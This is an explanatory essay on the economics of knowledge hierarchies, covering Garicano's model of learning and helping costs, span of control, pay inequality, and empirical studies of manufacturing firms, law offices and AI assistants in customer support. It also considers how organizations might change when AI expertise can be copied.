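# Knowledge hierarchies and AI: how organizations change when expertise can be copied for free

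## What is a knowledge hierarchy, and why would copying expertise change it?

A knowledge hierarchy is an organization in which workers handle common problems themselves and pass problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people above them. Economists use the idea to explain part of why firms have layers. It costs too much to teach everyone everything or to have everyone ask an expert about everything. Artificial intelligence makes the idea newly relevant because a firm with one skilled AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with the full skill of the original from the start.

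An IT support desk is a small knowledge hierarchy. First-tier staff take every call, handle common problems such as locked accounts and broken printers, and send unusual ones to a second tier of specialists. The usual rule of thumb, according to a Service Desk Institute guide for companies choosing a level of support, is to send up any problem that needs more than 10 to 15 minutes. The first-tier staff are the desk's production workers, who take on tasks directly and meet each problem first. The specialists are its problem solvers, who spend their time on questions that the production workers could not answer.

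The design of the desk depends on two costs. The learning cost, c, is what the firm spends to give one worker one more unit of knowledge. The helping cost, h, is the time a problem solver spends on each request for help. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), assigns the helping cost entirely to the person who answers, even when she turns out not to know the solution, since finding that out also takes time.

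Some invented numbers show how the costs interact. Suppose a first-tier clerk takes 20 calls a day and cannot solve two of them, and a specialist needs 24 minutes for each of those two. Each clerk then uses 48 minutes of specialist time a day, so one specialist working an eight-hour day can support ten clerks. The number of people in one layer for each person in the layer above is called the span of control. If better training cut the unsolved calls to one a day, the same specialist could support twenty clerks, but the firm would have to pay to train all twenty.

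Whether training is worthwhile depends on how often a problem comes up. Suppose a certain fault takes three days to learn, and each of ten clerks meets it once a year. Teaching all ten takes thirty days and saves only ten calls a year to a specialist. Teaching only the specialist takes three days, plus four hours a year to answer those calls. If every clerk met the fault every working day, the specialist would spend about 125 days a year answering calls about it, so training all ten clerks would take less time. Clerks therefore learn the common problems and leave the rare ones to the specialist. How clearly the work divides this way depends on predictability (λ in the models), which is how strongly problems cluster among the common ones.

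The economist Harold Demsetz summarized the principle in a line that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote: "Direction substitutes for education." The resulting arrangement is called management by exception, and firms can repeat it by adding a third layer for problems the second can't solve. In 1924, Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote that routine details never reached him. "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions," he explained. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites the passage as an early description of a knowledge hierarchy.

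The arithmetic leaves out the difficulty of finding the right person to ask. If every fault arrived with a label naming the person who could fix it, the desk would need only a directory and no hierarchy. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that such labels are hard to produce. A clerk who is stuck cannot tell whether her problem is slightly or extremely hard, or who has seen it before, so the most efficient way to search is to ask one level up at a time.

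### Why expertise stays with the expert

Labels are hard to produce and teaching is slow, largely because so much working knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. A firm can distribute codified knowledge in a manual, but tacit knowledge spreads mainly through practice and long exposure to somebody who has it.

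Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, retell a case from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka that illustrates how much work it can take to transfer a single skill. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They X-rayed loaves kneaded by the machine and by an artisan and learned nothing they could use. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, then apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel and spent months watching and practising how he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers needed another year of trials to make the machine reproduce the motion.

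In Ide and Talamàs's account of organizations, knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Applying it, however, takes rival resources, above all the time of the person who has it. A senior lawyer's instinct for a difficult case could in principle serve a thousand clients at once, but she can only work so many hours a day. Her firm therefore has a strong reason to have the layers beneath her handle routine work.

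### What a copy takes with it

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that contains the model's general skill. From here on, a "copy" means one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other instance. Much of the skill in the weights is a kind of tacit knowledge, since neither the model nor its developers can state most of it as rules. Chatterji and colleagues call it "machine-tacit" knowledge and point out that, unlike human tacit knowledge, it can be passed on by copying the weights, without explanation or apprenticeship.

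In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its most celebrated ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." Training is still expensive, but the firm pays for it once and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give every copy deeper expertise than any employer would buy for each member of staff. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. That doubt should apply more to the organizational forecasts than to the premise that expertise can be copied, because AI companies already serve many users at once from a single set of weights.

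An early, partial version of this happened when a large software company gave its customer-support agents a chat assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents in *Generative AI at Work* and found that those with access resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and assisted agents with two months on the job performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones, which suggests that the software had picked up habits the best agents had never written down. Customers asked for a supervisor less often, which is relevant to the layer above, though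 some customers may ask for a manager because they distrust the agent rather than because the problem is hard.

Copying the weights leaves some things behind, including context, which is the information a copy has received or gathered during its current work. Other copies lack this information unless someone or something passes it to them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a "parameter layer" of learned weights and a "context layer" of prompts, documents, stored memories and logs that a model receives while it runs.

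Their example is again a support desk. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and a human worker replaces it with an approved hardship exception. At first the correction exists only in that conversation. The system logs it, a quality team reviews it, and it becomes a reference answer that the assistant can look up in later cases. Engineers may then pair the bad reply with the good one as training data, adjust the model, and build the adjustment into its successor. Every copy of that successor starts work with the lesson already learned. Context can therefore turn into weights, but only through further training. Until then a firm can share the correction as a document, which is easy to duplicate, though each copy of the assistant that needs it must find it and use computing time to read it.

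Copying also does not supply computing time. The file costs next to nothing to duplicate, but running a thousand copies at once takes enough hardware for a thousand. This running cost is separate from the costs of training and duplication. Ide and Talamàs build the distinction into their model, where AI turns computing resources into agents that all have the same knowledge. Patel likewise expects computing power to replace talent as the limit on how much a firm can do.

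A firm also cannot copy a fact that no copy of the model has observed yet. The model's weights may contain everything ever published about refrigeration, but not the fact that one shop's freezer started making a noise this morning. Economists call such facts local knowledge, because people on the spot learn them first.

### Three meanings of "centralization"

People often ask whether AI will centralize organizations. "Centralize" has at least three meanings here, and an organization can be centralized in one sense but decentralized in another.

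Centralization can describe where problems get solved. When problem solving is centralized, production workers pass a large share of their problems up. Centralization can also describe who holds decision rights, meaning the authority to choose an action rather than the knowledge to carry it out. A support clerk may know that a customer deserves a refund and still need a supervisor's signature, so the clerk solves the problem but the supervisor makes the decision. By contrast, at the support desk that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, much of the expertise came from one shared model, but the support agent in the conversation was free to ignore it.

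In the 1980s, the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields moved decision rights from shop managers to headquarters without modern AI. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes the software that headquarters used to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should promote, whether it should call in extra staff and when it should hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. A shop manager might have known the neighbourhood's tastes better than anyone at headquarters, but did not have the authority to act on that knowledge.

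Concentration is the degree to which a few large organizations do most of an economy's production. It can rise while each of those organizations leaves wide discretion to its branches, and it can stay low in an industry of small firms whose owners decide every detail. In online selling, a few very large companies supply the tools, but Goldfarb observes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the millions of small sellers who use Amazon's marketplace and Shopify for logistics, payments and analytics still make their own business decisions.

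Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a single framework to predict less autonomy for local managers, larger firms and greater industry concentration. They may be right that the three move together, but each prediction needs its own evidence. Goldfarb's reply discusses the one-person billion-dollar company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about. Goldfarb says that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count such a company as centralization, but that it could equally count as radical decentralization. Much of this disagreement is about what "centralization" means. One person holds all the decision rights in the company, but AI copies may solve nearly every problem where it arises, without passing it to that person. Whether production becomes more concentrated depends on how many such companies there are and how much of the market each one takes, which the example doesn't specify.

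### What is left when expertise is not scarce?

Luis Garicano's 2000 model founded the study of knowledge hierarchies. In a slide presentation, Garicano (2025) starts from the premise that hierarchy exists to use tacit knowledge efficiently, and adds that AI can replace that use. If scarce expertise creates the layers of a hierarchy, what is left of them when expertise is no longer scarce?

Suppose every seat at the support desk has a copy of the same expert model, and a caller describes a fault that the first copy cannot fix. A human desk would pass the call to someone with better training, but here the copy at the next level has the same training. That copy could still help if it had more computing time to spend on the problem, a log of yesterday's calls that included one about the same fault, or the authority to approve a refund.

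Well before anyone worried about AI, economists also had explanations of hierarchy that did not depend on differences in skill. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention one line of work in which managers monitor the people below them, and another in which layers reduce delay because many people process information in parallel. Free copying removes the learning cost from the support desk calculation, but does not by itself settle whether a copy might need monitoring or how a thousand copies should divide up a day's calls.

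## How do the costs of learning and asking shape an organization?

Garicano's 2000 paper, *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, mathematically models the support desk's choice between training clerks and letting them ask. Garicano looks for the arrangement that gives the most output per member after subtracting the cost of training. He does not assume that the organization has layers. It could train everyone alike, have people take turns answering questions, or divide knowledge in some other way. He finds that a knowledge hierarchy is the best arrangement as long as it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem.

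### Working alone and asking for help

Everyone in the model starts with the same abilities and one unit of time. A production worker spends her unit on one problem, which arrives at random. She produces one unit of output if she has the solution, from her own training or from a colleague, and nothing otherwise.

All possible problems can be placed on a line, from most common to rarest. F(z) is the share of problems in the first stretch of length z, and f(z) is how frequent problems are at point z. Teaching one worker any stretch of length z costs cz, so a rare problem costs as much to learn as a common one. A worker with nobody to ask chooses z to maximize F(z) − cz. She learns up to the point where f(z) = c, where the next piece of knowledge would be needed just often enough to cover its cost, and doesn't learn to solve rarer problems.

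In an organization, a worker can ask a colleague for help, and each question takes h units of the colleague's time. Garicano sets h below 1 because explaining a solution takes less time than using it to produce. In the model, the worker loses no time by asking. She also learns nothing from the answer because, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out, the chance of exactly the same problem coming back is zero. This is a strong simplification, since a real clerk who has asked about a printer fault once can often fix it the next time. The model therefore probably overestimates how many questions experienced staff ask.

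### Why the best arrangement is a pyramid

Garicano proves four things about the best arrangement, whatever the exact mix of common and rare problems.

Each person either produces or answers questions, because training costs the same whether a worker uses it all day or for an hour a week. If two colleagues each spend half the day producing and half helping others, both must learn the common solutions for their own work and the rare ones for other people's questions. If one produces all day and the other helps all day, the first needs only the common solutions and the second only the rare ones, and the same work gets done. Production workers also all get the same training. If two groups were trained differently, one would yield more per head after the cost of its training and its helpers' time, and the organization would do better to train all production workers that way.

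Knowledge does not overlap between layers. A problem reaches a problem solver only after the production workers have failed to solve it, so she would never use the solutions they already know. The organization can save the cost of teaching her those solutions without losing any output.

Production workers learn the common problems. Suppose instead that they know a fault that comes up once in every 100 problems, while the problem solver knows one that comes up five times, and that both cost the same to learn. The workers then ask five questions about these faults for every 100 problems. If they and the problem solver swap what they know, the workers ask only one. The organization spends the same on training and solves the same problems, but uses less of the problem solver's time.

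The result is a pyramid, with each layer smaller than the one beneath it. If 1,000 production workers pass up 400 problems, and each problem takes 0.2 units of time, there is work for 80 problem solvers. If they can solve three quarters of these, the remaining 100 will occupy only 20 people in the next layer.

### How wide and how deep

To calculate the size of the layers, Garicano needs to specify how quickly problems become rare. He uses the exponential distribution, in which the share of problems beyond point z is e^(−λz). Each additional stretch of a given length therefore covers the same fraction of the remaining problems. With λ = 1, a stretch of length 0.69 covers half of all problems, and another 0.69 covers half of the remainder. A higher λ means problems are more predictable, in the sense that the same length covers a larger share of them.

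Suppose too that the organization can always add another, smaller layer, even one that needs only a fraction of a person's time. Every layer then has the same span of control, s, and the solution is short (ln is the natural logarithm):

- Span of control: s = λ/c − ln h
- Share of problems that production workers pass up: 1/(hs)
- Knowledge of a production worker: (1/λ) ln(hs)
- Knowledge of a problem solver: (1/λ) ln s

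Given the span s, the problem solver's limited time determines how much each layer has to learn. She serves s production workers. If each of them passes up a share p of problems, they use hsp of her time. She has one unit, so p must be 1/(hs). To keep their questions down to that share, production workers have to know the first (1/λ) ln(hs) of the line. The layer above her is s times smaller than hers, so she can pass on only one in s of the questions she receives. To do that, she learns a further stretch of length (1/λ) ln s.

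Two conditions determine the span. Training must continue until another unit is no longer worthwhile, and a person must be equally valuable in production and helping, since otherwise the organization would move people from one to the other. Let w be the value of a member's time, measured as output after training costs. Let V be the full cost of one unit of helping, including the time of people higher up who receive the questions the first helper cannot answer.

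One more unit of training for a production worker costs c and prevents λ/(hs) questions, each costing hV. Setting the cost equal to the saving gives V = cs/λ. With unlimited layers, every problem eventually gets solved, so a production worker produces 1, minus (c/λ) ln(hs) for her training and c/λ for the questions she asks, so w = 1 − (c/λ)[ln(hs) + 1].

On the helping side, each unit of help leads to 1/s units in the next layer, 1/s² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of s/(s − 1) units. Each unit costs w plus (c/λ) ln s for the helper's training. The total cost must equal V, so w = (c/λ)(s − 1 − ln s). Setting the two expressions for w equal cancels the ln s terms, leaving s = λ/c − ln h.

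The learning cost affects the span much more than the helping cost does. Halving c doubles the term λ/c, while halving h adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 of a person, whatever the other values are. Predictability affects the span and the share passed up only through the ratio c/λ, so making work twice as predictable has the same effect on both as halving the learning cost.

The formulas apply only if hs is above 1. If λ/c = 10 and h = 0.05, the formula gives a span of 13, so hs is 0.65, and production workers would have to pass up more problems than they receive. In such cases the organization does best to teach them nothing. They then pass up every problem, and a problem solver can serve 1/h of them, which is 20 here.

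### Cheaper learning and cheaper help

With λ = 1, a learning cost of 0.1 and a helping cost of 0.2, the formulas give the first row of the table below. The other rows halve one cost at a time.

| | Span of control | Problems passed up | Production worker's knowledge | Problem solver's knowledge | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, h = 0.2 | 11.6 | 43% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
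| Cheaper learning: c = 0.05, h = 0.2 | 21.6 | 23% | 1.46 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| Cheaper help: c = 0.1, h = 0.1 | 12.3 | 81% | 0.21 | 2.51 | 0.88 |

Both changes widen the span and raise output by almost the same amount, but they have opposite effects on how many problems production workers solve themselves. When learning costs less, production workers learn more and ask less, so each problem solver can look after more of them. When help takes less time, asking becomes a better substitute for training. The organization then does better to cut production workers' training by three quarters and let them pass up most of their problems than to keep everyone's training the same and use the saved time to double the span to 23. A wider span alone therefore doesn't show whether production workers are solving more problems or fewer.

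A lower learning cost also makes the hierarchy less valuable. At c = 0.1, a worker on her own would learn to solve 90 percent of problems and net 0.67 after training, so joining the organization raises output per person by 22 percent. At c = 0.05, she would net 0.80 alone, and the gain is only about 10 percent. The organization raises output by saving on learning, so the gain keeps shrinking as the learning cost falls toward zero.

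The number of layers an organization needs to solve, say, 99 percent of its problems is harder to predict. If learning becomes cheaper, people in every layer know more, so fewer layers are enough. If asking for help becomes cheaper, problem solvers also learn a little more each, which tends to remove layers, but production workers learn less and leave more problems for others to solve, which tends to add them.

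Either effect can be larger. For the costs in the table, halving the helping cost raises the required number of layers from 2.5 to 2.8 (the formulas do not round to whole layers). If the learning cost is five times as high, at c = 0.5, spans are only two or three people wide, and a small increase in what each problem solver knows matters more. Cutting h from 0.5 to 0.4 then lowers the number of layers from 5.3 to 5.2. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg say that a lower helping cost leads firms to use more layers. This is true at the wider spans in the table, but not in general.

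### One person at the top

The formulas determine the proportions of an organization but not its size. In the first row of the table, 1,000 production workers need 86 problem solvers, with seven people in the layer above them and about two thirds of a person in the layer above that. With 10,000 production workers, every number is ten times larger. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg find this unappealing because it means a small corner shop would use the same organization as Walmart, but only a few minutes of each person's time.

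Lorenzo Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg therefore added the condition that each firm has exactly one person at the top, reasoning that chief executives cannot easily replicate themselves. A firm's size then affects its structure. The chief executive's time is fixed, so a firm that grows a little without adding a layer has to train everyone further, or she will get too many questions. If the firm grows a lot, that training becomes so expensive that it is cheaper to add a layer of a few experts and reduce what everyone in the existing layers needs to know. Employees in those layers then earn less, because pay in this model compensates people for what it costs them to learn.

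### When managers must know their subordinates' work

The rule that layers do not overlap requires knowledge to come in separable pieces, which it often doesn't. A senior surgeon could hardly have learned the difficult operations without first learning the simple ones. Garicano considers an extension in which superiors have to know everything their subordinates know before they can learn anything harder.

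Production workers still handle the common problems, and the organization is still a pyramid, but senior people now cost more to train. Using the stretches from the first row of the table, a problem solver directly above the production workers would have to learn 3.3 units instead of 2.45. Someone one layer higher would have to learn 5.7, because she needs both stretches below her own. The organization therefore has more reason to protect senior people's time. In the exponential case, the best span at each level is λ/c multiplied by the cost of one person in the layer above, counting both her time and her training. That cost rises from layer to layer, so spans get wider toward the top instead of staying the same.

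Knowledge overlaps completely among copies of one AI model. The extension still describes people, though, because the organization pays again for the shared knowledge each time it trains someone to be a manager.

### A labour market with unequal people

Everyone in the 2000 model is equally able, and people differ in knowledge only because of the jobs they end up doing. Human employers have to compete for able people, so pay affects who works with whom. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, work out a simple version with at most two layers, in which people have different amounts of knowledge and cannot learn more. A manager with n workers, each with knowledge z, runs out of time when hn[1 − F(z)] = 1.

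This makes the best managers want the best workers. Suppose h is 0.2. A manager whose workers solve half their problems can supervise ten of them, and if they solve three quarters, she can supervise twenty. The extra ten workers add nine units of output under a manager who can solve 90 percent of all problems, but only eight under one who can solve 80 percent. The better manager can therefore outbid the other for knowledgeable workers. People with the least knowledge become production workers and those with the most become managers. Those in the middle work for themselves, as some lawyers do, because a manager would help them little and they don't know enough to attract a team.

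Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg then reduce the helping cost from 0.8 to 0.2 in a numerical example. Teams become much larger, and the biggest has 28 employees. The ratio of the highest to the lowest pay falls from 3.13 to 1.23 among production workers, but rises from 1.25 to 5.04 among managers. Across the whole economy, it hardly changes, going from 6.25 to 6.3.

Production workers' pay becomes more similar because teams are large enough for a few top managers to supervise nearly everyone. When teams were small, a slightly better worker got a much better boss, which made her time more productive. Now she and a weaker colleague have bosses of similar quality, and the colleague can easily get help with whatever she doesn't know. The economists call this effect "the shadow of superstars", and it most affects people who are almost good enough to be managers.

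Two years later, *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) presented the full model, in which people choose how much to learn and firms can have any number of layers. A person of ability α, on a scale from 0 to 1, pays t − α for each unit of knowledge, so learning is cheaper for abler people. The term t represents the technology of learning, and a cheaper searchable database, for example, lowers it for everyone.

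Pay, training, jobs and the number of layers all depend on one another, which makes the problem hard to solve. The economists solve it from the bottom up. First-layer managers choose how much their workers should know, second-layer managers do the same for first-layer managers, and so on up to the entrepreneurs, for whom passing problems further up would not be worthwhile.

The model has only one equilibrium. The least able people are production workers, the most able are entrepreneurs, and middle managers fill the layers between them in order of ability. At every level, more able people work under more able bosses. The less able learn less than they would if everyone worked alone, because they can ask for help, and they earn relatively less. The most able learn more, because they can use the solution to a rare problem on behalf of a whole team.

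Easier learning (a fall in t) and easier communication (a fall in h) again have largely opposite effects. When learning gets easier, everyone learns more, firms become smaller and have fewer layers, and pay becomes more unequal among both the less skilled and the highly skilled. When communication gets easier, pay becomes more equal among the less skilled and more unequal among the highly skilled. Economists who group databases and email together as "information technology" would therefore miss most of the model's predictions.

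Copies of a single AI model all have the same ability, so they would not sort in this way. The 2000 model, in which everyone starts out the same, therefore better fits an organization made up only of copies. The market version is more useful when people of unequal ability work alongside the copies, because AI can then change which jobs people take and whom they work with.

### Incentives, labels and tasks that affect one another

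Garicano's 2000 model assumes no conflicts of interest. Everyone wants the organization to produce as much as possible, production workers refer exactly the problems they should to problem solvers, and problem solvers answer as well as they can. This lets Garicano isolate the costs of knowledge. If layers of hierarchy appear even when everyone wants the same thing, the need to supervise shirkers cannot be the only reason for them.

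Real people may not pass problems on when they should. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos study a worker who looks at a case and is then the only one who knows what it is worth. For example, a lawyer may get a personal injury claim that needs more trial experience than she has. Suppose specialists pay her a flat fee for each case she refers. A fee high enough to make her give up a valuable case will also tempt her to refer weak ones that she should handle herself. Flat fees work when the more skilled person sees the cases first, because that person wants to keep the most valuable ones anyway. But in a knowledge hierarchy, the less skilled workers see problems first and pass them up, so flat fees fail.

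The lawyer could ask for a share of the winnings instead. The specialist would then do all the remaining work for only part of the reward, and might not try very hard. On some valuable cases, this would reduce effort so much that the less experienced lawyer keeps the case. A partnership can get such cases to the specialist, because both lawyers agree in advance who will take which cases and how they will divide the income. But each partner then has less reason to work hard on the cases she keeps.

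Knowledge hierarchies are so often firms partly because experts and clients can mislead each other. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg showed in 2006 that if everyone knew how hard each question was and how much each expert knew, independent consultants could sell answers and the outcome would be the same as in a firm. In practice, a consultant can overstate her knowledge, and a client can pretend that a hard question is easy. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe later work by William Fuchs, Garicano and Luis Rayo, who found that selling answers one at a time is inefficient when both sides can do this. Under the efficient contract, the experts own the output and pay the production workers partly by results, which is close to how many law firms and consultancies operate.

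Other economists explain the hierarchy entirely by incentives. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), working on one task helps a person judge work on similar tasks, and superiors' reports influence their subordinates' pay. The important property of a task in this account is how easily someone can check it, and even a very common task can be hard to check.

The hierarchy also depends on how much it costs to find out who can solve a problem. Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2024), in *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems*, model workers who can screen a problem, at a cost, to learn this. If screening a problem costs as much as solving it, Garicano's hierarchy is still the best arrangement. If screening costs little, workers screen every problem that neither they nor the top managers can solve, and send it straight to someone who can instead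 of passing it up layer by layer. They send the rest of their unsolved problems to the top managers without screening them.

These models also assume that knowledge lies along a single line. In the market versions, the more knowledgeable of two people can do everything the other can, so it is always clear who should help whom. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives knowledge two dimensions and requires a solver to know enough in both. A good lawyer and a good engineer might then each solve problems the other can't, and a patent dispute might need both of them. When people's strengths differ in this way, it is no longer clear who ranks above whom.

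In Garicano's model, each production worker draws her own problem, and whether she solves it doesn't affect anyone else's work. Roy Radner, and later Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, built models in which people have to combine information that is spread across an organization. For example, two clerks at a support desk might each promise the last spare laptop to a different customer because neither knows what the other has just done. Teaching them more about laptops would not prevent this mistake.

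## Do human firms behave as the model predicts?

Garicano's model predicts that people lower down solve more problems themselves when learning gets easier, and pass more of them up when asking for help gets easier. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication let ministers take those decisions back. Better information, by contrast, means nurses can now diagnose and treat many complaints that used to need a doctor.

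### Databases and intranets in 950 manufacturing firms

Bloom and colleagues looked for both patterns in manufacturing. In 2006, a team of 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at randomly chosen firms with between 50 and 5,000 employees. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The economists could match 950 of the firms, in the United States and seven European countries, to a commercial database of the software each used.

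The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The economists combined these answers into a score for the plant manager's autonomy. The interviewers also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

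Bloom and colleagues used three technologies as proxies for the two costs. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on stock, orders, production and finance into one system. Suppose a fire shuts down the firm that supplies filters to an exhaust factory. A plant manager with ERP can see which orders are at risk, move the remaining filters to the most urgent ones and find another supplier, without calling headquarters. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software similarly helps production workers solve design and machining problems themselves. Bloom and colleagues treat both as lowering the learning cost, and intranets, the private data lines between a firm's sites, as lowering the helping cost.

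The table compares firms that had each technology with similar firms that did not, after adjusting for country, industry, size, education and several other differences.

| Technology | Outcome | Predicted change | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy | Up | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | Down | −0.19 standard deviations |
| CAD/CAM | Workers control pace and tasks | Up | +10 percentage points |
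| Intranet | Workers control pace and tasks | Down | −4 percentage points (could be chance) |
| CAD/CAM | Plant manager's span of control | Up | +28% |
| Intranet | Plant manager's span of control | Either way | −2% (could be chance) |

Wherever the model makes a clear prediction, the effect goes in the predicted direction, though the effects on plant managers are modest. A difference of 0.19 standard deviations would move a manager from the middle of the autonomy ranking to about the 58th percentile. Only about 3 percent of plants had CAD/CAM software, so the results for it depend on very few firms. The number of computers per employee made no clear difference to autonomy, which fits the model, because a computer makes both learning and asking easier.

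The interviewers asked who makes decisions, whereas Garicano's model is about who solves problems. Bloom and colleagues assume that whoever has the knowledge also gets the right to decide. That is plausible on average, but it means the study tests the model only indirectly.

### Did the software cause the change?

ERP and intranets had opposite effects on autonomy, which helps to rule out other explanations. If the software mattered because it helped plants coordinate with one another, both technologies should have made headquarters less necessary and increased autonomy. If it mattered because headquarters could see more and no longer had to rely on managers with their own agendas, both should have reduced autonomy. If it mattered because machines took over routine work, ERP and CAD/CAM should have left people lower down with fewer decisions to make.

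The economists also checked some of these explanations directly. The effects were no stronger in firms where coordination should matter more, such as multinationals and firms that operate in several industries. Adjusting for the share of a manager's pay that came from bonuses barely changed the estimates.

A firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP, so autonomy could lead to ERP rather than the reverse. Bloom and colleagues therefore needed a factor that affected whether a firm had ERP but had no other connection to autonomy. They used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to use ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not of its competitors', so a general enthusiasm for technology near Walldorf does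 not seem to explain the pattern. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines, which should matter most in industries that rely heavily on those lines. Where lines were expensive, firms in those industries had fewer intranets and more autonomous managers.

These tests support the predicted direction, but the estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Installing ERP appears to raise autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, about ten times as much as in the simple comparison, based on only 161 firms. The estimate for intranets is even larger in magnitude, at −2.8, and much less precise. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring the technologies may have made the estimates in the simple comparison too small, but they also say that distance and line prices predict use of the technologies less strongly than they would like.

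### How growing firms add layers

In the version of the model with one person at the top, pay rises when a firm grows a little but falls in the existing layers when the firm grows enough to add another. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg tested this on French manufacturers in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015), using occupation codes to sort employees into up to four layers. Firms that expanded a lot tended to add a layer, and average pay in their existing layers fell. Firms that expanded slightly and kept the same layers paid more in all of them. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this result to argue that firms choose their structure and revise it as they grow.

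The model correctly predicts lower average pay in the existing layers, which is surprising because one might expect a fast-growing firm to raise pay throughout. But the firms chose when to reorganize, so the result is a correlation. A firm that expands quickly may also hire many young people at once, which would lower average pay in those layers even if the jobs required as much knowledge as before.

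The Covid-19 pandemic offers a test whose timing firms did not choose. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online résumés to infer the layers of American public companies. If people often move from one job title to another but rarely back, the second title probably ranks higher, while frequent moves in both directions suggest that the titles belong to the same layer. After the pandemic began, the number of layers in pharmaceutical companies rose by about 4 percent relative to other companies, and the increase remained after they adjusted for hiring.

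This is stronger causal evidence than the French study, though 4 percent is less than half a layer in a company with ten layers. The pandemic also brought drug companies government contracts and emergency approvals, which may have required extra managers for reasons unrelated to difficult questions from lower-level employees.

Even the number of layers is uncertain. In October 2025, Ewens and Giroud estimated an average of ten layers per company. Their revised paper, which uses the résumés of 18.1 million employees, gives an average of six.

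### What lawyers gain from working in hierarchies

Law firms are a natural place to look for knowledge hierarchies, because associates do the routine work and partners handle the difficult parts. Garicano and Hubbard (2004), in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, studied thousands of American law offices using confidential data from a 1992 census. A lawyer in a large city can specialize in a narrow field and still find enough cases to use what she knows, so she has more to gain from leaving routine work to associates. In larger markets, where lawyers were more specialized, a larger share of them worked in hierarchies, and each partner had more associates. Garicano and Hubbard found evidence against two other explanations, that big cities have a different mix of cases and that large firms are simply organized differently.

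Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also describe later work in which Garicano and Hubbard found that more knowledgeable partners work with more knowledgeable associates and lead larger teams. The model predicts this matching, but reputation would produce it too. A prestigious firm attracts good partners, good associates and plenty of clients even if the partners never answer an associate's question.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) fitted the market version of the model to data on lawyers' earnings and organization to estimate how much lawyers gain from hierarchy. They calculated what would happen if lawyers in the same office stopped dividing work by difficulty, and concluded that hierarchy raises output by at least 30 percent. It also widens pay gaps, so that a lawyer at the 95th percentile earns 4.8 times as much as the median lawyer, compared with 3.7 times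 without hierarchy. They call these effects "substantial but not dramatic" and explain that legal problems are diverse and solutions usually have to be tailored to the client.

Nobody observed a law office before and after it gave up its hierarchy, so the 30 percent estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it. Associates may also work long hours because they hope to become partners, and in other economic models such contests for promotion produce large pay gaps at the top.

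### Firms that adopt AI

An AI assistant should lower the learning cost, because a worker can use it to solve problems she would otherwise have to study or pass to a manager. This fits what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among support agents, whose customers asked for a supervisor less often once the agents had an assistant. But AI can also lower the helping cost, such as by drafting a manager's answers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* describes a similar disagreement about digital tools in general. Some observers fear a "digital Taylorism" in which managers use software to tighten their control, while others point to flat firms and open-source communities that use software to operate with few managers. In Garicano's model either could happen, depending on which cost falls more.

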